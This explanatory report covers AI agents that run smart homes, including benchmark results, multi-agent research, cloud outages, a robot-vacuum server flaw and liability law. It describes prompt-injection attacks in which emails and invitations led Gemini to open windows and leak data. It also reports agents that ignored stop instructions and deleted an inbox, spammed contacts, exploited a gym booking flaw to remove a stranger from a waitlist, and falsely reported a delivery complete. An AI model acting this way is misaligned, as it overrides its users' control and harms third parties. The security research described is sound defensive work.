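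The agent's list of devices doesn't cover the whole home. An older lock that works only with its maker's app wouldn't appear on it, and the house in the example might have nine windows but only one window sensor. The agent can truthfully say that the window it checked is closed, but if it said the house was secure, it would be guessing about the other eight. A careful agent would tell the resident which windows it couldn't check.

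The agent may have wrong information even about the devices on the list. When a sensor's battery dies, the platform may keep showing its last reading, such as "closed", for some time. Whether anyone is home is even less certain, and BGR's *How To Fix The 5 Most Common Problems With Google Home Automations* lists wrong estimates of this among the common problems. If the agent wrongly concludes that the home is empty, it may lock out someone who is putting out the rubbish.

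An agent can reduce this uncertainty by checking several sources. Before locking up, it could check the phones' locations, the last movement in the hall and recent camera events, then ask the resident if these sources conflict. But agreement between sources is weaker evidence if the same fault can affect them all. For example, if the home's internet connection fails, a cloud-based agent may lose the cameras and sensors together.

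### How many people have this?

No public count shows how many households let an agent run their home, but Google's requirements suggest that few use its Home MCP. Users have to live in the United States, pay for the Advanced plan, have an agent and configure a cloud project. Shivam reported in September that Google hadn't said when it would expand access.

Home Assistant is available to far more people, but its users are hard to count because the software runs on their own computers and sends usage statistics only if they opt in. OpenClaw gathered more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026, but people can star a project without running it. Many people who do run OpenClaw use it to sort email or write code and have never connected it to any home devices.

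## Does connecting the parts make a more capable system?

The agent that found the back door ajar had to combine readings from several products, because none of them held the explanation alone.

Connecting the products may have created an ability that none of them had, or the language model may have supplied the ability and the devices only gave it more to read and operate. The answer affects what a household should buy. If connection creates ability, each new device should make the home more capable, but if the model supplies it, a better model may help more than ten extra sensors.

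### Drexler's network of services

The idea that limited parts can add up to general ability is older than today's assistants. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against the common picture of very advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He starts from the services AI systems provide to people, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. A complex service can combine several narrower ones, and some services exist only to coordinate others. Drexler argues that a broad enough collection, properly integrated, would amount to general intelligence even though nothing in it acts as a general agent.

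Such a collection also has to handle tasks that nobody planned for. Drexler's solution is to include a service that develops new services, so the collection can build one when it lacks it. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research too.

His example of a safe service is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops, so long-term planning would not help it.

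Drexler's argument depends on tasks that divide cleanly into parts, a coordinator that gives each part to the right service, and a way to produce whatever is missing. The tasks in a smart home divide fairly cleanly, because heating, locking and cleaning are already separate jobs with their own devices. A language model can act as the coordinator. But the home can't produce everything it lacks. An agent can create a small new service by writing an automation in a minute, but it can't add a motor to a window. A home therefore falls short of the comprehensive collection of services that Drexler describes, however well its parts work together.

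### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply a similar idea to agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. They call this a patchwork AGI.

In one small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from those documents, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

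A large network can become general in this way only if its agents differ in their skills or tools and can find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues consider standards such as MCP as important here as the agents' own skills. Connecting agents must also be cheap, or the network will stay sparse. Specialised agents must also remain worth using, which the researchers expect because an expensive general model is more than most tasks need.

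A connected system could become more capable gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how the sudden change might happen. In the model, better routing or clearer messages can suddenly shift a group of agents into coordinated work even though no individual agent has improved, so tests of the individual agents would miss the change. However, the model's agents are idealised, and crude ones can sustain only a simple division of labour, such as one agent writing code and another reviewing it.

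Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The house with the open door passes this test for one task, but the lock and the camera aren't agents and contribute readings rather than skills. The financial example has a related weakness, because one agent with all the tools might be able to write the report alone. Each agent would then be unable to write it only because of how somebody had distributed the tools, not because the task is beyond a single agent.

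The researchers would also count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs. The neighbour who empties the dehumidifier's tank does such a job, but the family chose the objective. The researchers say their proposals concern a large future network, not the agents people use now.

### The case for crediting the model

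Drexler wrote before developers had shown how many jobs one large language model can do. Training a separate system for each job looks wasteful when developers can train a single model on very broad data and adapt it to each job with little extra work. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and choose a thermostat setting. Even Alexa+'s "experts" are largely sets of instructions and connections around shared models. On this view, the general ability comes from training, and devices only add to what the model can sense and change.

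This view also assumes that a strong model would reason about as well in a bare flat as in a house full of sensors, and that a weak model would remain weak in either. The last assumption is that a single model can manage the whole job without help from others.

Researchers can test these claims separately by changing one thing at a time. If they change the model but keep the same devices, any difference in results comes from the model. They can also keep the model and change the number of devices, or keep both and divide the work among several agents.

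### Eighteen models in the same homes

Early prototypes showed that a language model could direct household devices. Sasha (2024) turned vague requests such as "make it cozy" into plans for devices. SAGE (2024) called one device function at a time and read the result before choosing the next.

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison, using a simulator with 17 types of device that follow Matter's rules. One air conditioner cools the simulated room gradually, and two cool it faster. The simulator can also speed up time, so testing an evening's dishwasher schedule takes moments. The researchers gave 18 models 600 tasks. Half of the tasks were impossible, so an agent might have to explain, for example, that the kitchen has no heat pump.

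The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed. Each figure comes from 50 tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible | GPT-4.1, possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a state, such as the kitchen's humidity | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Act on a hint, such as "it feels sticky" | 80 | 50 | 44 |
| Carry out an explicit command | 86 | 92 | 84 |
| Do something at a set time | 60 | 100 | 50 |
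| Do something when an appliance finishes | 72 | 92 | 46 |
| Make two appliances finish together | 56 | 44 | 34 |

Some failures would not have bothered a resident. GPT-4.1 often made lights fade in over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked the brightness immediately, before the fade had finished. When the researchers allowed a three-second delay, the model's score on hints rose from 44% to 62%. Other mistakes were worse. When asked to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, the model turned on the one in the living room instead of reporting that the kitchen had none.

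The smallest model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, completed none of the tasks, although it had the same devices and tools as GPT-5.1. This is strong evidence that most of the system's ability comes from the model, which has to choose the steps for the devices to carry out.

But connecting the model to the home also helped, because the model could use the home's responses to correct its mistakes. In over 40% of the successful cases of explicit control that Seo and colleagues analysed, the agent first sent an invalid command, then read the error message and corrected itself.

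When an agent schedules commands, the simulator confirms that it has stored them but sends no error if they fail later. Seo and colleagues chose this because conditions in a real home can also change between planning and execution. They then asked the agent to review its schedules before and after the commands ran. It repaired at most 18.5% of the failures involving one appliance's finishing time, and none of those involving two appliances. When the system told it immediately that its commands had failed, it repaired 55% to 67%. The researchers call that an upper limit, because real homes often can't detect failures that quickly.

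More reasoning helped, but it was slow. GPT-5.1 took over 100 seconds on several types of task, including those where the user only hints at what they want. The delay hardly matters when scheduling a dishwasher for midnight, but few people would wait that long for an assistant to respond to a remark that the room is stuffy.

### Do more devices help?

The simulated homes in *SMH-Bench* range from small apartments to a home with 31 rooms and 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.2% in one test setup and 83.5% in the other across all task types, including automations, which were hardest for the models.

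All the models that the researchers compared by home size did worse in the complex home than in the simple ones. Gemini's score fell from 95.3% to 83.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. Both Gemini figures are higher than its overall average in that setup, so they probably cover only some of the tasks. An agent in a home with more lamps and sensors has more ways to pick the wrong one, and the tasks there may also be harder in other ways. Still, the scores clearly fell, when one would expect them to rise if each device made the system more capable.

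A comparison of the two setups provides stronger evidence that the connection helps. In one, the model received a summary of the home and had to answer in a single attempt. In the other, it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices and had to look up their states. Looking up states helped greatly with unclear requests, such as a complaint that the dining room "feels like a steamer". Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of unclear requests from the summary and 91.3% when it could look up states.

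The number of devices in a household is therefore a poor measure of what an agent will be able to do. A humidity sensor in the dining room helps an agent decide whether to cool the room or dry the air, while twenty more coloured bulbs mostly give it a longer list of devices to search.

### Passing the butter

Simulations can leave out the delays and physical mishaps that happen with real devices. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a real building by connecting them to a small wheeled robot built on a base from iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuums. The study came from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical jobs. The robot's own software made the map and avoided obstacles, while the language model chose each action, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending someone a message.

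The overall job was to bring a person some butter. The researchers ran each task five times per model. For comparison, three people who did not know the tasks or the building in advance operated the robot remotely with the same tools.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
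| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The people used the same robot and controls, so the hardware can't explain the gap. The models' failures also had little to do with fine movement. Grok 4, for instance, announced that the butter had arrived and began docking six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specially for robots, averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

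Each model attempted each task five times, so 40% means two successes, and one lucky run can change a score by 20 points. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, until the robot happened to drift round the corner. The zeros for noticing an absent person are more convincing, because all six models failed all five times.

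Physical mistakes also compound. At one point a model detected what might be stairs and moved the robot closer to take a photo to warn the researchers. It misjudged the distance, and the robot drove off the edge.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. In separate robot tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had a composite score of 0.115 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview had 0.389. These scores aren't comparable with Butter-Bench's, but they suggest that a better model can do more with the same robot. On a good run, a general chat model could move a plate from a counter to a stove, but none could control a humanoid robot without a separate program already trained to move it.

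### When several agents beat one

None of the home experiments tests Tomašev and colleagues' claim that a group of agents can do more than its members. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested it on other kinds of work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
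- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work and reviews the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task as equals.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other.

The single agent and the teams had the same tools and instructions, and equal computing budgets so that a team couldn't win merely by working longer. The tests covered 260 combinations across nine models and six sets of tasks. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent, as a relative change.

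| Type of task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a centralised team averaged 63.1%. The team's agents could research filings and news at the same time, and the lead agent combined their findings. This is the best evidence here for the patchwork idea. The single agent had all the team's tools, so the gain came from organisation alone, which partly answers the objection about tools.

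Connecting agents can also make a system less capable, as in Minecraft planning. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did necessary work, and communicating with each other used up effort the agents needed for the task.

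Some household jobs are easier to divide among agents than others. To help decide whether to replace a boiler, one agent could study last winter's heating data while another collects quotes and a third looks up subsidies. Securing the house for the night is harder to divide, because what to do about the back door depends on what both the lock and the sensor show. Splitting that job among a lock agent, a camera agent and a heating agent would mostly add messages between them.

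Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The best models carry out explicit household commands far more reliably than that, so extra agents have little to improve. The threshold isn't strict, however. On office tasks, a single agent averaged 62.9%, but the decentralised team did slightly better.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, in which a lead agent checks the others, amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on the text the agents produced. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so although a lead agent is useful, a team without one doesn't fail 17 times as often.

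The researchers' formula for predicting performance explains a little over a third of the variation in scores. It does better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing. Adding more agents does not reliably improve a team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit levelled off or reversed as the group grew, because the agents repeated each other's work and spent more effort on coordination.

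For most household jobs, these results favour one capable model with good access to the devices over a group of specialised agents. The likely exceptions are research jobs that can be split into separate parts.

### Ten steps in a row

Errors add up over the steps of a long job, as they do over the choices behind a single voice command. If each step of a ten-step job has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% per step increases that to about 90%.

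Retrying helps more than one might expect. Suppose the agent notices every failure and tries again once with the same 95% chance of success, both of which are generous assumptions. Both attempts at a step then fail only 0.25% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 98% of the time.

| Assumption, with 95% success at the first attempt | Ten steps all succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 60% |
| The agent notices half the failures and retries those once | 77% |
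| The agent notices every failure, but a retry works only 60% of the time | 82% |
| The agent notices every failure, and a retry works 95% of the time | 98% |

SimuHome gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Agents rarely noticed their own scheduling mistakes and fixed only about 60% of those the system pointed out. A model that has misunderstood a request may well misunderstand it again. The 60% in the table is only an illustration, since SimuHome's tasks were difficult.

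The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but in a home they often share a cause. If the only problem is an internet connection that fails on one evening in twenty, all ten steps succeed on the other nineteen. The job then succeeds 95% of the time rather than 60%. However, retrying during the outage does not help.

If a lamp doesn't come on, an agent can send the "on" command again without doing any harm. Retrying a purchase is riskier. If an agent orders groceries and the page freezes, the order may have failed, or the shop may have accepted it before the confirmation could load. If the agent tries again, the family may get two deliveries and pay for both. Some payment systems let software attach a unique number to an order, so that a repeat with the same number doesn't charge the customer twice. An agent that taps buttons on a screen may have no way to supply that number,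 and would have to check the order history before trying again.

If an agent unlocks the wrong door and notices ten minutes later, it can lock the door again, but someone may already have come in. A high success rate after retries is therefore a poor measure of how safely an agent handles doors. The chance of a wrong action on the first attempt matters more, and an approval step before the command does more good than a check after it.

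### Why results on long computer tasks don't carry over

Agents' results on general tests have improved much faster than the home studies would suggest. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the estimated time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported 214 minutes for GPT-5, although it later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By May 2026, it estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which is too long for its current tasks to measure reliably.

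Given that progress, the home results look dated. Butter-Bench and SimuHome tested models from 2025, and Tomašev and colleagues cited a horizon of under three hours when they described most agents as unable to complete long tasks. A household that connects one of the latest models should get better results than these studies found. As single models improve, part of the argument for a patchwork also weakens, because a general agent that can do a whole job has less need for specialised partners.

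Nobody can convert a time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, into a score for running a home. GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. In Butter-Bench, it failed five times out of five to notice that someone had moved to another place, which a person does at a glance. The time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to its difficulty within programming, but a poor guide to whether a model will manage a household task such as waiting for somebody to pick up the butter.

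A success rate of one half is also more useful to a programmer than to a household. If an agent's code fails its tests, the programmer can easily discard it and run the agent again, but a family can't undo a night with the front door unlocked. Even an 80% success rate would be low for a lock, and the horizons METR publishes for 80% success are much shorter than those for 50%.

Tests of computer use have a similar limitation. In OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, each task starts from a state that researchers prepared, and a script checks the result. These tests are relevant to ordering groceries through a website, which is also done on a screen, but less relevant to controlling household devices, because a home has no prepared state to return to. A resident may unplug the camera to charge a phone, or move the lamp that the agent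 used yesterday. A faulty heating rule that the agent wrote in June may still be in place in December, when the agent reads a low temperature in the bedroom and looks for the cause.

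## What new failures does connection bring?

A stranger can't use email to control a lamp that has no access to email, and a thermostat with its own clock keeps heating the house when a distant data centre breaks down. An assistant that links these devices to an inbox and a company's servers removes both protections. Conflicts between fixed rules, like the open window that disarmed the alarm, stay within one household, but other failures come from outside it or spread beyond it.

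### A message that opens the windows

A language model receives both its user's request and the emails it reads for that user as text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection happens when a model treats text from outside as an instruction from its user. The result is a bad answer if the model can only talk, but if it also controls a boiler, a stranger may be able to turn on the heating in the user's flat.

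*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and phone apps and on Google Assistant. The researchers attacked their own accounts, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents of the kind anyone can send. The attacks opened windows, switched on a boiler, streamed video of the user, revealed the user's location, deleted calendar events and passed on private emails.

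The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. This figure does not measure how often attacks succeed. Their scale, adapted from one for cars, combines how practical an attack is with the worst harm it could do to the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Switching on a boiler counts as moderate harm, and opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in. Stealing someone's emails counts as critical, so a threat can rate very high without affecting any device.

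Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. It then added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that screens incoming text for hidden instructions. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 attacks. According to DIGIT, Google's security team also said it had not seen such attacks outside research.

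The study predates Gemini for Home and tested older models, so it doesn't show how exposed a household is today. Google's defences have probably improved, but its assistants also do more with what they read. Gemini Spark can start work when an email arrives, without its user asking about it.

Screening has to recognise each new trick, so it will sometimes fail. Separate permissions for reading and acting are more dependable. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer names three abilities that are risky in combination: access to private data, communication with the outside world, and exposure to untrusted content. OpenClaw has all three. A household can remove one of them, for example by using one agent for email and a second, with no access to the email, for the heating.

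This separation removes much of what makes a connected agent useful to the household. An agent that leaves the hall unheated after reading the plumber's cancellation is acting on a message from outside, just as it would be if the cancellation were forged. Blocking only the most dangerous actions, as Google does with unlocking doors, keeps more of that usefulness, but the block has to cover the right actions, since a ban on unlocking doors doesn't stop an agent from opening a ground-floor window.

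### Agents that deleted, sent and cancelled

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails.

Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that her inbox was too big. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was in the earlier part and the summary omitted it, so the agent still had the task but not that condition.

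Meta's AI alignment director wrote to OpenClaw four times in about three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on wiping her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she said. Other users told her afterwards that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the single word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Few people in her position would have thought to send that word alone.

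The extent of the damage is unclear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Some agents may act too fast for even a quick reaction to stop them. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer's programming agent allegedly deleted more than 400 files a second.

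Two other owners had agents that sent unwanted messages. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts, The Star reports. Boxmining's writer had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord and believed he had disconnected the old account. While he slept, the agent tried to restore the WhatsApp connection, and each message from his girlfriend triggered an automated reply asking her to pair with the agent. Withdrawing a permission is evidently harder than it looks, because the owner has to find every place where the program stored it.

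In a fourth case, the agent pursued its owner's goal in ways that were unfair to other people. An Australian man called Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to get him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed the stranger at the top, which moved him from fourth place to third.

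Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), points out that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved this method and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The booking software was also flawed because it never checked whether the person cancelling a booking owned it, as The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains. A human customer could have used the same flaw, but few would have looked for one to get into a fitness class.

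These are individual stories, mostly from enthusiasts running a program that was only months old, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. None of the four involved a household device, but the same causes would apply to one. An instruction such as "Don't unlock anything until I say so" could be lost in a summary just as easily as Yue's was.

### Why people approve without reading

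Yue had asked for an approval step in the chat, where the instruction could be lost as the conversation grew. Tom's Hardware describes a safer place for such a rule, a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and her agent wrote the rule there after the damage. But a rule in a file is still only an instruction to the model. If the email service gives the agent a key that can read email but not delete it, the agent cannot delete email even if the rule is lost.

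Even an approval step that always works depends on the person answering. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in a thousand is wrong. The household will see a wrong request about once every 50 days, after correctly approving about 999 others. Spending ten seconds reading each request would take about 20 hours a year and catch about seven mistakes, so people may understandably stop reading them.

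Success has much the same effect as repetition. Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" because the same job had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her test was sensible, but it couldn't reveal a fault that appeared only with a large inbox. A household that tests an agent on three lamps and then adds the locks could make the same mistake.

An assistant can ask for approval less often and describe the consequence when it does. "Delete 412 emails from your personal account?" is harder to approve without thinking than "Allow email tool?" But asking less often means the software has to judge which actions matter, and it will get some of them wrong. Other limits work without anyone reading each request, although each has its own drawbacks.

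| Limit | Effect in these cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to email | Yue's agent could only have suggested deletions | The owner has to do the deleting |
| Deleted items stay recoverable for 30 days | Yue could have restored everything | Private messages stay in the account for longer |
| At most ten messages an hour | Boyd and his contacts would have received ten in the first hour, not hundreds | The agent can't send a party invitation to 30 guests at once |
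| Messages only to people on a list | Random contacts would have heard nothing | The owner has to add the plumber before the agent can write to him |
| No cancelling of bookings | The stranger would have stayed on the waiting list | The owner has to cancel his own classes |

The 30-day limit works well for a home agent's digital actions, but there is no equivalent for operating a door or for a message that somebody has already read.

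### One cloud behind many products

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies, which use it to run their websites and connected products. On 20 October 2025, it had an outage that began at around 3 a.m. US Eastern time. Amazon blamed the system that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses devices use, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). People reported that their Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working. Some Alexa users couldn't set alarms and had to turn their lights off by hand, TechRadar (2025) reported.

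An overnight outage affected owners of Eight Sleep's Pod, a bed system that heats and cools its user. Alex Browne's bed stayed nine degrees above room temperature. "Backend outage means I'm sleeping in a sauna," he wrote, in a post that MacTrast (2025) quotes. The company's chief executive apologised and promised to work through the night on a fix. The bed had no offline mode at the time, so a data centre fault could stop owners from cooling their beds.

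A doorbell, a speaker and a bed can all fail at once if they run on the same cloud, though a buyer might reasonably expect them to fail at different times. A second brand is a poor backup if it uses that cloud too, and buyers can rarely tell from the box which cloud a device uses. An agent that coordinates all the devices adds another dependence, because it stops working if its model provider has an outage, even if the devices themselves still work.

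Running devices locally prevents most of these failures. A household can run its rules on a hub or a small computer at home, and choose devices with a switch or dial that works without a network. It then has to install updates, keep backups and replace the computer when it breaks, which may happen while the person who understands it is away. It also can't easily run the whole assistant at home, because the models that fit on an ordinary home computer are much weaker than those in the cloud. The smallest model in the SimuHome tests completed no tasks. A reasonable compromise is to keep control of heating, lights and locks local and let the cloud assistant send them requests, so that they still work if the cloud fails and the assistant stops responding.

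An outage usually ends within a day or so, but the outage is permanent when a maker shuts down its servers. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* gives two examples. Bose announced in October 2025 that it would end support for its SoundTouch smart speakers, which would make them ordinary speakers. Spotify's Car Thing, a music player for cars, stopped working altogether when support ended in 2024.

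Google's oldest learning thermostats fared better. In October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations, and their owners could no longer control them by phone. But the dial and the stored schedule still work, because the thermostat runs its control loop itself. Before buying any connected device, it is useful to check what it can do without the internet. Devices that work offline may have fewer functions, since makers tend to run the most advanced ones on their servers. They also stop getting security updates when support ends, so it is safer to take them off the network after that.

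### One flaw and 7,000 vacuums

Early in 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI programming tool to work out how the vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI, communicated with the company's servers, and then connected with the digital key for his own machine. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could have watched strangers' rooms through the cameras, listened through the microphones and drawn up floor plans of their homes.

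TechSpot's count of more than 10,000 devices probably includes DJI's portable power stations. DroneXL (2026) reports that the power stations used the same servers and had the same problem.

DJI and its critics disagree about how well it handled the repair:

- DJI's account is that a routine internal review found the flaw in late January, before outside researchers reported it.
- Automatic updates followed on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL reports that the first didn't reach all of DJI's servers, and that a spokesperson declared the flaw fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed a journalist thousands of vacuums still reporting in.
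- The access had definitely ended by 11 February, according to Keller.
- On 17 February at least one other weakness that Azdoufal had found was still open, and DJI promised to fix it within weeks.
- By 10 March DJI had declared the repair complete and promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, as DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data and attributes the unusual activity mainly to researchers' tests. These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company whose servers had the flaw.

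Few buyers could have avoided this by shopping carefully. The Romo had three security certifications and encrypted its connection to the servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data on its way to the server, but here the server sent the data to the wrong customer. DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for storing its room maps on the device, but that didn't prevent the exposure either. The mistake resembles the one in the gym's booking system, where the server also failed to check who owned what. Such mistakes used to stay hidden partly because finding them took skill and patience. Azdoufal had help from an AI tool, and Andrew's agent found the gap in the gym's system in a single evening without anyone telling it to look.

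The central servers that exposed every Romo also let DJI repair them all within days, without owners having to do anything. If each vacuum had worked only within its own home, one server flaw couldn't have exposed them all, but a flaw in the vacuum's software might have remained in thousands of homes whose owners never install updates. The surest protection against someone watching through a device's camera is to buy a model without one. A vacuum without a camera will navigate by lidar but will probably be worse at recognising cables or pet waste on the floor.

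### Who is liable when several companies did part of it?

Suppose a family leaves for a week in January and tells its assistant to turn everything off. The assistant includes the heating, the smart-home platform passes on the command, and the thermostat turns the heating off, although it could have held a minimum of five degrees. The pipes freeze and burst. Each company can argue that its own part worked and that the family asked for everything to be turned off.

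Contract terms tend to place the risk on the user, as Google's do for Gemini's screen automation. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users who don't read its guidelines, and that the project is for "tech savvy people". His opinion isn't law, but the project's open-source licence also offers the software without any warranty.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. If a defect causes injury, damages private property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer has to pay even if it wasn't negligent, and it can't exclude this liability in its contract terms. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among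 themselves.

The family with the burst pipes would still have to show that something was defective. Under the directive, courts must consider how a product will foreseeably work with others, which makes it harder for the thermostat's maker to claim it never expected a command from an assistant. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A log showing which program sent which command would greatly help the family.

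The directive has gaps that matter for the cases above. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may exclude OpenClaw. A purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim, and neither is a loss of privacy by itself, so owners of an exposed vacuum would have to rely on data-protection law. Devices already in people's homes stay under the older rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

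In the United States, liability for defective products is mostly governed by state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The law on purchases is clearer. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Someone whose agent books the wrong non-refundable holiday may therefore be bound by the booking, unless the seller or card company agrees to a refund.

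The stranger whom Andrew's agent removed from the waiting list lost too little for anyone to sue over, but the question of responsibility is the same. Andrew set the goal, Anthropic's model chose the method, OpenClaw carried it out and the booking software allowed it. Neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had commented when Bonk (2026) reported the case in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit concluded that a customer who uses an agent is the one accessing the website. That reasoning protects people's freedom to use agents, but it could also make them responsible for what the agents do on the website, though an Australian court wouldn't have to follow it.

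Sometimes the injured person can't find the agent's owner. Willison describes how, in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming project. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the agent's anonymous owner to contact him, and the owner eventually did. Willison adds that some readers doubted whether the agent had acted on its own, because an owner can easily order such a post and then blame the software. A court would want to know whether the owner had ordered the post, and the best evidence is likely to be on the owner's computer.
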